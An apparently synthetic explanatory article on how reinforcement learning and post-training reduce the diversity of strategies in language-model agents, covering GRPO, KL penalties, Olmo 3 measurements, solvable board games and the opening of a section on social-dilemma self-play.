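# Diversity of strategies in multi-agent training of language models

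## What strategy diversity is and why training may reduce it

Strategy diversity is the number of distinct approaches to a task that an agent, or a group of agents, uses reasonably often. In a language-model agent, a language model (a neural network that predicts text) chooses actions such as searching the web, running code or writing to another agent. Developers train these agents by letting them attempt tasks and rewarding successful attempts. The agents get better at the tasks, but in many experiments they also end up with fewer ways of doing them. Researchers disagree about whether training several agents together, as rivals or as partners, would restore the lost diversity or reduce it further.

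Suppose a company keeps one table of employees and another of departments, and someone asks an agent for everyone who works in a department based in Lisbon. One correct database query joins the two tables and then filters the result by city. Another finds the Lisbon departments in a subquery and then selects the employees who work in them. These queries use different strategies. Renaming the columns in the first query would change its wording but not its strategy. Moussa, Lee and Kumar (2026), in *EliteReplay*, make the same distinction by comparing the grammatical structure of queries and ignoring surface details. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) found that variety of phrasing held steady or rose in trained models while variety of meaning fell.

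### From predicting text to earning rewards

A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language-model agent, the policy is the trained model itself. One complete attempt at a task, from first action to last, is a trajectory (engineers also say "rollout"). The reward is a number that scores the attempt, for instance 1 if the query returns the right rows and 0 if it does not. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, write the goal of training as

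J(θ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, sₜ and aₜ are the situation and the action at step t, R is the reward, and γ is a factor slightly below 1 that shrinks later rewards. The average E runs over the trajectories that the policy produces. Nothing in the formula depends on how many different kinds of trajectory earn the reward.

Training starts with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict a vast body of text, much of it from the web. All later stages are called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example responses. In preference training, it shifts towards responses that people or another model judged better. In reinforcement learning, it makes its own attempts and learns from their scores. Any of these stages can make a model's behaviour less varied, and the stage that reduces variety most differs from one model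 to another.

A widely used method of reinforcement learning is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. It samples a group of attempts at the same task, scores each one, subtracts the group's average score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the attempt's advantage:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean) / (standard deviation).

Training then makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If four of eight attempts succeed, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure has an advantage of −1. If all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

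### Why equal rewards do not keep strategies equal

Suppose that three of the four successful queries used joins and one used a subquery. All four have the same advantage, but joins get three upward updates and the subquery gets one. The model then writes joins more often in the next round, so joins receive an even larger share of the upward updates.

Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, turn this into a theorem for a simplified setting. Take two correct strategies with current probabilities π₁ and π₂. The expected change in the logarithm of their ratio after one update is

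η · A⁺ · K · (π₁ − π₂),

where η is the learning rate, A⁺ the advantage that all correct attempts share, and K the size of the group. The leader's lead therefore grows, and grows faster the larger it is. An even start is no protection, because a finite sample is seldom perfectly even. In their controlled experiment GRPO amplified whichever correct answer chance had favoured. The loss is also hard to undo. A strategy with a probability of 1% turns up in a group of sixteen attempts only about 15% of the time, and a strategy that does not turn up gets no reinforcement.

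A policy that spreads evenly over all the correct strategies earns the same reward as one that always repeats a single strategy. Repeated sampling pushes the policy toward one strategy. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes another source of imbalance, in which an outcome that the model can reach by many routes gets more of the training signal than an equally good outcome with few routes. In the paper's experiment, adding a term that rewards randomness did not prevent the collapse.

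These are small, idealised problems in which each strategy is more or less a separate option. In a real network, an update on one task also changes behaviour on others. Still, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, found the same pattern in a language model. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on puzzles including graph colouring, where the solver must give connected points different colours. On a puzzle with six valid colourings, the model became more accurate, but its correct answers became concentrated on one colouring. Across five kinds of task and three training methods, the variety of its correct answers fell in 14 of 15 comparisons.

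### Measuring the variety that remains

Entropy measures how evenly probability is spread over the options:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

If a model gives each of the six colourings a probability of 1/6, the entropy is log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits. If it gives one colouring a probability of 90% and each of the other five 2%, the entropy drops to 0.70 bits, the same as for about 1.6 equally likely colourings. If it always gives the same colouring, the entropy is zero. Entropy also depends on what counts as an option, so a model can have high entropy over words but low entropy over strategies, or the reverse.

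Another common measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, is a poor measure of diversity, though researchers often use it as a stand-in. Ten copies of the same correct answer count as much as ten different correct answers. An agent that solves a task 20% of the time has a pass@10 of 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, in either case. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was correct on all 1,024 attempts at a set of colouring puzzles, but d'Aliberti and colleagues found that eight attempts at a puzzle contained only 1.16 distinct colourings on average. Moussa and colleagues compared two training methods whose pass@128 on database questions was nearly identical, at 73.7% and 74.8%, and found that one produced 6.2 distinct correct strategies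 per question and the other 9.1.

### Training against other agents

In self-play, a model trains against current or earlier copies of itself. The opponent improves as the learner improves, so the task never becomes easy and the model needs no human examples. According to *An observation on self-play*, the method is attractive because the best strategy can be immensely complex even when the rules are very simple.

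Such training may naturally settle at an equilibrium, a set of policies where no agent could do better by changing only its own policy. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to play each gesture a third of the time, since an opponent can exploit any other mixture. When drivers choose a side of the road, everyone driving on the right is an equilibrium, and so is everyone driving on the left. Equilibrium play can therefore be varied or uniform, depending on the game.

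### Three things called diversity

People use the word "diversity" for variety among agents, for variety in a single agent's behavior, and for a further property of the whole industry. These don't always occur together. The drivers in the driving example all behave the same way, while a single rock-paper-scissors player varies his own moves.

Variety can exist within one policy, when the same model takes different routes on repeated attempts at a task, or across a team, when its agents take different routes from one another. A team of six agents can cover all six colourings even if each agent always produces the same colouring and so has zero entropy. Six copies of a policy that chooses uniformly at random will cover only about four of the six on average, because some copies choose the same one. A team can therefore gain from coordination even when every member is fully varied.

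It is harder to establish how much models from different developers vary. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and scored how similar the answers were in meaning. Average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and some models shared whole phrases. But answers to the same request are bound to resemble each other somewhat. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, looked at pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. They found that 20% to 32% of those pairs exceeded 0.8, the level that Jiang and colleagues treat as convergence. The original pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so some of the effect remained. There is no matched sample of human answers, so nobody can yet say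 how much of the resemblance is specific to models.

Models that each use a narrow range of strategies may also differ in which strategies they use. On puzzles with several right answers, d'Aliberti and colleagues found that different models settle on different answers, and that mixing two models' answers covered more solutions than either model alone.

### When variety is worth having

Variety is most plainly useful in search. When a program can easily check answers, it helps to make many attempts, but attempts that all fail in the same way are wasted. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gave models 128 attempts at each task on WebShop, a simulated shopping site. The pre-trained version of Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, solved over 85% of the tasks at least once, while the post-trained version solved 56%. The experimenters gave simple scaffolding only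 to the pre-trained model, because it made post-trained models worse. Variety also helps when a request is ambiguous. "Employees of a department" may mean the current staff or everyone who ever worked there, and an agent that considers only one reading will miss the other however often it tries.

Strategy diversity can also make a policy more robust when conditions change. If an update to the database software breaks one of six working strategies, a policy that uses all six equally keeps five sixths of its successes, whichever one breaks, while a policy that uses one strategy 90% of the time keeps only a tenth if that strategy breaks. Lochab and colleagues prove that using the strategies equally minimizes the worst-case loss. The proof assumes that nobody knows in advance which strategies will fail, and a policy based on a good forecast could do better.

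Similarly, an agent that has practised only with copies of itself may have learnt a convention like driving on the left, and will do badly with an unfamiliar partner that learnt to drive on the right. Practising with both kinds of partner at least gives it a reason to check which convention its partner follows before choosing its own.

Finally, similar models can fail together. Three checkers that each miss 10% of errors will all miss the same error one time in a thousand if they are independent, but one time in ten if they are effectively the same checker. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces the formal version of this worry to Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), who showed that a scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off when everyone adopts it. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions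 and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, though some of the answers may have leaked into the training data. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that how alarming such a figure is depends on how much correlation one expected, because many models will miss a hard question even if they have little else in common.

### When it is not

A user who gets one attempt cares about reliability. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time completes ten tasks in a row only about 35% of the time, so a developer has good reason to move probability away from weaker strategies. In the WebShop test, post-training raised the share of tasks that Gemma solved on every attempt from zero to 26%, but it also raised the share that Gemma never solved from 12% to 44%. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how many attempts the user can make.

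The case against variety is even stronger for safety rules. If a model refuses a dangerous request 99% of the time, someone who asks a hundred times has a 63% chance of getting an answer, by the pass@k formula. Whether the model refuses should therefore vary as little as possible, though how it explains the refusal may vary.

Sometimes a task has one right method. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a small model two ways of solving arithmetic puzzles: working forwards from the starting number, which suits puzzles that ask for the result, and working backwards from the result, which suits puzzles that ask for the starting number. At first the model chose between the methods at random and got about 80% right. Reinforcement learning on harder puzzles taught it to match the method to the puzzle, and accuracy rose to at least 95%. Models that had learnt only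 one method levelled off at around 50% or 60%, and reinforcement learning did not lead them to discover the other. Varying the method on any single puzzle therefore lowered accuracy, but knowing both methods made the improvement possible.

### Sutskever's conjecture

In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Ilya Sutskever, founder of the AI company Safe Superintelligence, said that models resemble each other because their developers pre-train them on much the same data. He said they begin to differ somewhat in post-training, because each developer designs its own reinforcement learning. This is compatible with the finding that post-training narrows models, because two models can each lose strategies and still become less alike if they lose different ones.

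He was less impressed by self-play as researchers used to practise it, because he thought it trained too narrow a set of skills, chiefly negotiation, conflict and strategising. He thought it survived in related methods, such as debates between models or a judge rewarded for finding mistakes in another model's work. He hoped competition more generally would produce diversity, saying, "The natural response to competition is to try to be different." If several agents work on one problem and can inspect what the others are doing, an agent that sees a rival already pursuing an approach will doubt whether to pursue it too, and will look for something else.

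Sutskever offered this as a possible incentive, without experimental evidence, and it may not be enough on its own. An agent has to gain more from a new approach than from copying one it can see succeeding, which depends on how duplicates are rewarded. If the agents are copies of one narrow model, they may also all respond to the same work by choosing the same alternative. An experiment could test the conjecture by counting strategies before and after agents train together, then comparing the change with that in agents trained alone for just as long.

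## Olmo 3 and board games: alternatives lost during post-training

To judge whether training agents together preserves the diversity of their strategies, one first needs to know how much diversity a single model loses when trained alone. Outsiders can rarely measure this, because most developers publish only the finished model. For its open Olmo 3 models, the Allen Institute for AI also released the training data and a snapshot of the model after each stage of post-training. Constantinos Karouzos, Xingwei Tan and Nikolaos Aletras used these snapshots in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* to find the stages at which diversity disappears.

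### Three routes from one base model

The study covers 13 models of about 7 billion parameters, all derived from the same pre-trained base model, which Olmo's developers trained further in three ways.

The Think route produces a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The developers first used supervised fine-tuning on about 2.3 million worked answers written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. They then did preference training with direct preference optimization, followed by reinforcement learning with a variant of GRPO on problems with checkable answers. The Instruct route has the same three stages, but its model answers directly, and its fine-tuning data come from more sources, including several GPT models. The RL-Zero route skips the first two stages and applies reinforcement learning to the base model.

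Each model answered every prompt 16 times, on 15 tasks that ranged from school mathematics and programming to news summaries, stories and questions about contested values. Karouzos and colleagues measured the diversity of the answers in four ways. The first measure counts distinct sequences of words. The second turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then averages the distance between pairs of answers. The third uses a classifier to judge whether answers contradict or follow from one another. The fourth, the Vendi score, converts the similarities between answers into an effective number of different answers, so 16 identical answers score 1 and 16 unrelated answers score 16.

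The table shows how much diversity of meaning changed at each stage, averaged over the 15 tasks, in percentage points of the base model's diversity.

| Route | Imitation | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The effective number of answers fell from about 3.4 in the base model to about 1.8 in the finished Think and Instruct models. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, it fell to 1.3, so 16 attempts had little more variety than one. In the Think model's stories, the word-level score rose from 0.23 to 0.80, but the average distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

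Reinforcement learning can reduce diversity, even if the table suggests otherwise. On the Think route, little diversity remained by the time this stage began. The Instruct model still had some on GSM8K, and reinforcement learning alone removed 37% of the base model's diversity. The RL-Zero models kept most of their diversity but improved much less, solving 50% to 61% of the GSM8K problems on one attempt, against 93% for Think. How much diversity they lost also depended on the reward. Models rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity, while those rewarded for passing code tests kept 88%.

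Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between Think and Instruct mainly to the data. Two teachers with similar habits supply a narrow set of answers, and a model that imitates them well will be narrow too. The Instruct route supports this explanation. Its imitation stage starts from the Think model that had already been through imitation, rather than from the base model, and retraining on the broader data restored a median of 40% of the lost diversity. Imitation therefore lowered or raised diversity depending on the data.

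The same detail weakens the comparison, as the three researchers acknowledge, because retraining a narrowed model on almost any new material might make it more diverse. A better test would train copies of one base model on the same number of examples, drawn from two teachers for one copy and ten for the other. Broader data also seem to have delayed the loss of diversity more than they prevented it, since both routes ended with a little over a third of the original diversity.

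The written reasoning was another possible cause of the lost diversity, so the researchers made the Think models answer without it. Accuracy fell by 18 points on GSM8K and 32 on harder geometry problems, but the diversity of the answers did not recover. The loss was therefore in the model's weights, not in the format of its output. However, the researchers measured only final answers, so they would have missed differences in strategy between lines of reasoning that led to the same short answer.

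### Errors removed and alternatives lost

Training is meant to remove a base model's many different mistakes, which also reduces diversity. To separate this effect from the loss of good alternatives, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity again among only the correct answers on six tasks with checkable answers. On a test of following precise formatting instructions, 83% of the drop in diversity remained. The figure was 57% to 64% on mathematics, and 38% and under 10% on two sets of short programming problems, where most of the lost diversity had therefore come from wrong answers.

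The remaining loss of diversity reduces the benefit of voting, which here means taking the most common answer from 16 attempts. On GSM8K, voting raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points and the Think model's by 0.4. Think had less room to improve, so a fairer comparison uses two models of equal accuracy. On a set of algebra problems, an RL-Zero model and the Think model with its reasoning switched off were both right about 49% of the time. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as diverse, and voting raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for the Think model. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, voting made every model less accurate because the misconception was often the most common answer.

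### Board games where every good move is known

Nobody knows how many good ways there are to solve a school algebra problem, so it is hard to say how much diversity an ideal model would keep. Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, got round this by using games that a computer can solve. They chose ordinary tic-tac-toe and three relatives: one on a board of 15 cells, one on the corners of two joined cubes, and one on a 5×5 board where the aim is to occupy the corners of a square. For every position, a search program lists all the optimal moves. (On the 5×5 board it looks only four moves ahead, so its list there is a good approximation.)

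This makes it possible to calculate how much entropy a player of given accuracy could have. If a position has n legal moves, k of them optimal, and the player chooses an optimal move with probability p, entropy is highest when the player spreads p evenly over the optimal moves and the rest evenly over the others:

H_max = h(p) + p log₂ k + (1 − p) log₂ (n − k),

where h(p) is the entropy of a choice between two options with probabilities p and 1 − p. Take a position with six legal moves, three of them optimal. A player who is right 90% of the time can have at most 2.05 bits of entropy. A perfect player can still have log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. Going from 90% to perfect therefore costs at least 0.47 bits, and any further loss is unnecessary.

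Sha and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on four sets of examples for each game. The sets had the same positions and the same number of examples. Two sets always showed one optimal move for a position, and the other two showed every optimal move. Within each pair, one set gave only the move and the other added a written analysis of every legal move. They then sampled eight moves from each model in each of 200 positions per game. Half of these positions were not in the training data.

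Fine-tuning on one move per position raised accuracy, but entropy fell faster. Most of the fall came in the first few passes through the data, before the models became accurate, and left entropy well below the ceiling. With written reasoning, entropy ended close to zero on the training positions, even though several moves were equally good.

Two features of the design partly explain this. The single move was always the first on the solver's list, so a model that always plays one move has learnt exactly what its examples contained. Estimating entropy from eight samples also gives values that are too low, averaging 1.38 bits instead of 1.58 for three equally likely moves. This bias explains part of the gap below the ceiling, but it cannot explain values near zero.

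Reasoning also narrowed play without any fine-tuning. Across the games, models and sets of positions, entropy was lower with reasoning than without it in 21 of 24 comparisons, and in the other three the model was already almost deterministic. Accuracy rose substantially only in ordinary tic-tac-toe, so finding better moves doesn't seem to explain the drop in entropy elsewhere. Sha and colleagues suggest that reasoning strengthens a slight preference the model already has, though they did not test this directly.

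By contrast, removing the reasoning did not restore variety in the Olmo Think models, but those models had learnt to answer only after reasoning, so switching it off put them in an unfamiliar situation. Qwen3-8B can run with or without reasoning. The experiments also used different tasks and measures of diversity.

Models that were trained on all the optimal moves and wrote out their reasoning were about as accurate on familiar positions as those trained on only one, and they kept much more entropy. They also stayed competitive on new positions. Without the reasoning, training on all the optimal moves preserved variety but often left the model less accurate. This training also requires someone to know the alternatives in advance, which is easy in tic-tac-toe but much harder when an agent is repairing software.

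A simpler idea is to raise the temperature, which makes a model sample less likely words more often. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.8 increased the entropy of the original model's complete games by 0.73, but by only 0.09 after fine-tuning on single moves. If nearly all the probability is on one move, sampling at a somewhat higher temperature will still mostly produce that move.

Changing the prompt can also narrow play. Sha and colleagues used an automatic search to find a prompt that made the original model play better. Against an opponent that follows a fixed scoring rule, the model had played 96 distinct games out of 200. With the new prompt, it played 6 distinct games and was still a weak player.

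### Why maximising reward narrows a policy

The board-game models were trained only to imitate examples. Reinforcement learning has no demonstrated move to copy, and the narrowing has different causes. Some of it comes from chance in sampling, as in the join-and-subquery example, and some comes from the objective itself.

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. Training then looks for the policy π that maximises

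Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ).

Here y runs over the possible strategies, r(y) is the average reward of strategy y, π_ref is the reference policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

Suppose we move a sliver of probability from one strategy to another. At the optimum no such move can help, so an extra sliver must be worth the same whichever strategy receives it:

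r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) − β = c,

with the same constant c for every strategy. Solving for π(y) gives

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. For two strategies a and b, Z cancels and the odds are

π*(a)/π*(b) = [ π_ref(a)/π_ref(b) ] · exp( (r(a) − r(b))/β ).

Suppose the reference policy uses joins 60% of the time and subqueries 40%. If both earn the same reward, the exponential is 1 and the odds stay at 60:40, or 1.5:1. If joins earn 0.1 more and β = 0.02, the exponential is e⁵, or about 148, and the odds in favor of joins rise to about 223:1. If subqueries earn 0.1 more instead, they end up with 99% of the probability. With a stronger penalty, β = 0.1, the same reward gap would multiply the odds by only 2.7.

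A gap of 0.1 need not reflect anything important. It could come from a small deduction for long answers, or from one method working 90% of the time and the other 80% for reasons the agent cannot control. Yet the optimal policy uses the favored method almost exclusively. When rewards are equal, the optimal policy keeps the reference policy's proportions, so a 99 to 1 split remains 99 to 1.

GX-Chen and colleagues concluded in the title of a 2026 conference paper that *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse*. According to Karouzos and colleagues' summary, the objective's target has a single peak by construction. By the formula above, this should happen when β is small and rewards differ even slightly, or when the reference policy already favours one strategy. But if two strategies are equally likely under the reference policy and earn the same reward, the target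 has two equal peaks.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum but draws nearly the opposite conclusion, that the penalty prevents collapse. An exponential is never zero, so every strategy that the reference policy uses keeps some probability. That probability can still be very small. At 223 to 1, a group of sixteen attempts would include the rarer query only about 7% of the time. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* attributes collapse to maximising average reward, and treats the penalty as a counterweight that developers must tune carefully. That seems the best reading of the formula, since a smaller β lets reward differences move the policy further from its starting point.

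Many developers now leave out the penalty, as Olmo's did in the reinforcement-learning stage. When β is zero, any strategy with a lower average reward than the best one should eventually disappear. If several strategies have exactly equal rewards, chance in sampling determines which of them remain.

Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, analyse how those accidents favour strategies that were already common. They identify two biases. One is selection bias, the effect described above, in which a strategy missing from the sample gets no reward. If a model uses one correct strategy 6% of the time and another 0.6%, the first has a 39% chance of appearing in eight attempts and the second about 5%. If only the first appears, the update treats the second as though it had failed.

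Under reinforcement bias, each correct strategy gains probability in proportion to its starting probability, even if training finds them all. Suppose one strategy starts at 6% and another at 0.6%. If both become five times as likely, the first rises by 24 percentage points, to 30%, and the second by 2.4, to 3%. The ratio between them stays at ten to one, as the formula implies. Reinforcement bias therefore preserves an existing imbalance but doesn't worsen it as selection bias does. The proofs assume that developers draw one batch of attempts from the base model and then find the exact optimum. Real training draws new batches from a policy that is already shifting, so a strategy missed early can also be missed in later rounds.

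### Better at one attempt, worse at many

In mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer, training usually raises pass@1 but lowers pass@k for large k. Gai and colleagues compared a model before and after GRPO. With one attempt per problem, the trained model's solve rate was 9.5 percentage points higher. The lead shrank to 0.7 points at 2,048 attempts, and at 8,192 the trained model was 3.8 points behind.

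This has led some researchers to argue that reinforcement learning adds no new ability and only makes the model more consistent at what it could already do. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation. They think training does teach new abilities, but developers continue for too long with problems the model can already solve. ("RLVR" is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic check.)

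They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model for mathematics, on about 7,500 problems. The model went through the problems 20 times, making eight attempts at each one on every pass. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, pass@1 on two difficult test sets rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Over the full run, the share of training weight on problems that the model solved at least seven times out of eight rose from 16% to 64%.

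If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its success rate is probably near 1/8. Its pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds, would then be 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, which is almost exactly 1. More training on that problem cannot raise pass@256, but it can still concentrate the policy on the solutions it already produces most often. Because all problems share the same weights, this concentration may remove unusual approaches that other problems need.

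Chen and colleagues overstate this step when they say that any success rate high enough to produce one success in a group of eight makes pass@256 practically 1. A problem with a 0.5% success rate will produce a success in about 4% of groups of eight, but its pass@256 is only 72%. Most problems with an observed success will be easier than that, so the argument should still hold on average.

They also have more direct evidence. Some problems that the base model failed 256 times became solvable during ordinary training, though more problems went from solvable to unsolvable. Some of these changes must be luck, since a problem with a success rate of 0.2% can easily go unsolved in 256 attempts. In a second experiment, they trained only on problems that the model had just failed all eight times. On the harder test sets, this raised pass@256 above the base model's, whereas training on problems with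 more successes lowered it. This supports their view that the choice of problems matters. It does not directly show that strategies disappeared, since pass@k does not measure how many strategies a model has.

### Changing the objective

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. In one comparison, Chen and colleagues used a method that gives successes less weight than failures. The base model solved 28.5% of OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, with one attempt per problem and 78.5% with 256 attempts. After 20 passes of training, the figures were 38.5% and 73.7%. After five passes, they were 36.3% and 77.4%, so stopping early lowered the one-attempt score by about two points but avoided most of the loss at 256 attempts.

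They also developed a method that weights each problem by how much further training could raise pass@k. Problems with no success in eight attempts get the most weight, and easy problems get none. Standard GRPO gets no training signal from a group of attempts that all fail. The new method makes those attempts less likely, which leaves more probability for approaches the model has not tried. On OlympiadBench, it matched the base model's 78.5% with 256 attempts, but with one attempt it scored 37.1%, below GRPO's 39.6%. Its largest gain was on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, from 53.3% to 63.3%, but that is only three of the competition's 30 problems.

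Another approach keeps a penalty but reverses its direction. The usual KL penalty takes its average over what the current policy does. Once the policy has dropped a strategy, the strategy hardly enters the average and its absence costs little. Forward KL takes the average over what the reference policy did:

Σ π_ref(y) log( π_ref(y) / π(y) ).

The forward KL penalty grows without limit as π(y) approaches zero for something the reference policy did often. With the 60-to-40 queries, a policy that stops using subqueries entirely has a usual penalty of only 0.51 (before multiplying by β), but its forward penalty is infinite. Statisticians call forward KL "mass-covering" because it forces a policy to give some probability to everything the reference policy does.

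Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They found the training problems that the model already solved reliably and saved its correct answers. During training they penalised the model for making those answers unlikely. On the other problems they applied no penalty and trained only for reward. They also tried the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric compromise between the two directions. The training data were database questions, and the tests were Bird, which resembles the training data; Spider, which has other databases; and a set of mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

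| Training | Bird, one attempt | Bird, 16 attempts | Spider, 16 attempts | Mathematics, several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Usual KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

The direction of the penalty made almost no difference on Bird, where the usual KL and forward KL scored within half a point of each other. But on Spider and in mathematics, the mass-covering penalties preserved skills that the other methods lost. Much of this benefit may come from practising old correct answers, regardless of the direction of the divergence. None of the trained models in the table reached the untrained model's score on Bird with 16 attempts. When Li and colleagues applied the Jensen–Shannon penalty to all the training problems, the model did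 reach it, scoring 76.6%, but its single-attempt score was 57.4%, lower than with plain GRPO.

Developers can also reward entropy directly, though some researchers report gains from raising entropy and others from lowering it. Gai and colleagues found that an entropy bonus helped only on the tasks with more correct solutions per problem. The bonus lowered pass@8 by 9% on logic puzzles with an average of 1.5 solutions and by 6% on mathematics problems with 3.7. On Countdown, where the player combines given numbers to reach a target, it raised pass@8 by 1% on an easier version with 6.5 solutions and by 3.4% on the full version with 15.7. A plausible explanation is that more randomness helps when there are many right answers to find and otherwise mostly produces mistakes, though four tasks are few to support a general rule.

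Their own method, differential smoothing, gives correct attempts a larger advantage if the model assigned them a low probability. It also penalises unlikely incorrect attempts more, which discourages random errors. On mathematics tests, this raised pass@1 by 0.2 to 2.9 points over GRPO and pass@64 by 0.5 to 6.7. In the comparison up to 8,192 attempts, the model ended 1.6 points above the base model instead of 3.8 below. An unlikely attempt may differ only in its wording, so the method does not specifically reward new strategies. Rewarding agents explicitly for different strategies requires a measure of difference, which can itself be unreliable.

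*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes a more radical change, dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability. Common outcomes then no longer benefit from turning up more often, and the policy settles on probabilities proportional to rewards. Two outcomes with equal rewards end up equally likely even if one started out much more likely, which no choice of β in the usual objective would achieve.

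### How much was already there after pre-training

All this assumes that post-training causes the loss of alternatives. Ilya Sutskever suggested that models resemble one another because they learn from much the same text, and Jiang and colleagues are the obvious source of support for this. In their best-known example, they asked each of 25 models 50 times for a metaphor involving time. They reported that the answers fell into two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

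When Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the exercise with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, 80.5% of the 750 answers mentioned a river. The many other images, including pickpockets, glaciers and candles, were rarer. In a set of answers from 43 models that Jiang and colleagues shared with them, 90.2% used a river and 3.3% used weaving. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried. So the two clusters do not hold up, but models from different companies still favour the same image.

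That agreement could come from shared pre-training data or from post-training. Karouzos and colleagues describe the models in the original study as aligned, meaning that they had also been through post-training. Olmo 3 learnt to imitate models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI during post-training, and if other developers do the same, their models could become more alike at that stage. Separating the two causes would require giving the same requests to different companies' base models.

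The Olmo evidence is much stronger for the loss of diversity within a single model. All 13 models share the same pre-training, so it cannot explain why some kept 93% of the base model's diversity and others about a third. Pre-training still matters because it sets the starting odds, which rewards then multiply in the KL formula. A strategy that is rare in the pre-training text starts post-training at a disadvantage, and the model may lose it even if it works as well as more common ones.

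Researchers also disagree about whether users can recover the lost variety without retraining. Jiang and colleagues thought that the remedy had to come in training, after a sampling method meant to increase diversity barely helped. Karouzos and colleagues reached a similar view after finding that switching off reasoning did not restore variety. Schaeffer and colleagues disagree, because the rarer metaphors already appear under an ordinary prompt, and they found that changing the prompt reliably increased the measured diversity of answers. Both sides could be right about their own cases. A prompt can draw out a metaphor that the model already produces occasionally, but it may do much less for a tic-tac-toe move whose probability fine-tuning has pushed close to zero. Sha and colleagues searched only for prompts that increased wins, not for prompts that made play more varied.

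## Social dilemmas: agents trained against each other converge on greed

The models in the previous section trained alone, so their rewards didn't depend on what other agents did. Sutskever hoped that competition would give agents a reason to differ. Social dilemmas are a hard test of that hope, because each player gains by acting selfishly but everyone does worse if everyone acts selfishly. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several open models against copies of themselves in three such games. All of the models became greedy with ordinary reinforcement learning. A modified method produced cooperation in most runs, though it doesn't reward agents for keeping several strategies.

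### Three games

The first game is the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In every round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, then see what the other did. The table gives one player's points.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

The training data of language models probably includes much discussion of this game, so the experimenters left out its name and labeled the two actions A and B.

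In Split No-Comm, two players divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls. Each item of a given kind is worth either 1 or 10 points to a player. Both players can see all the values but cannot send messages. Each player requests a number of hats, books and balls, and if the requests for one kind total more than ten, the game divides those ten items in proportion to the requests.

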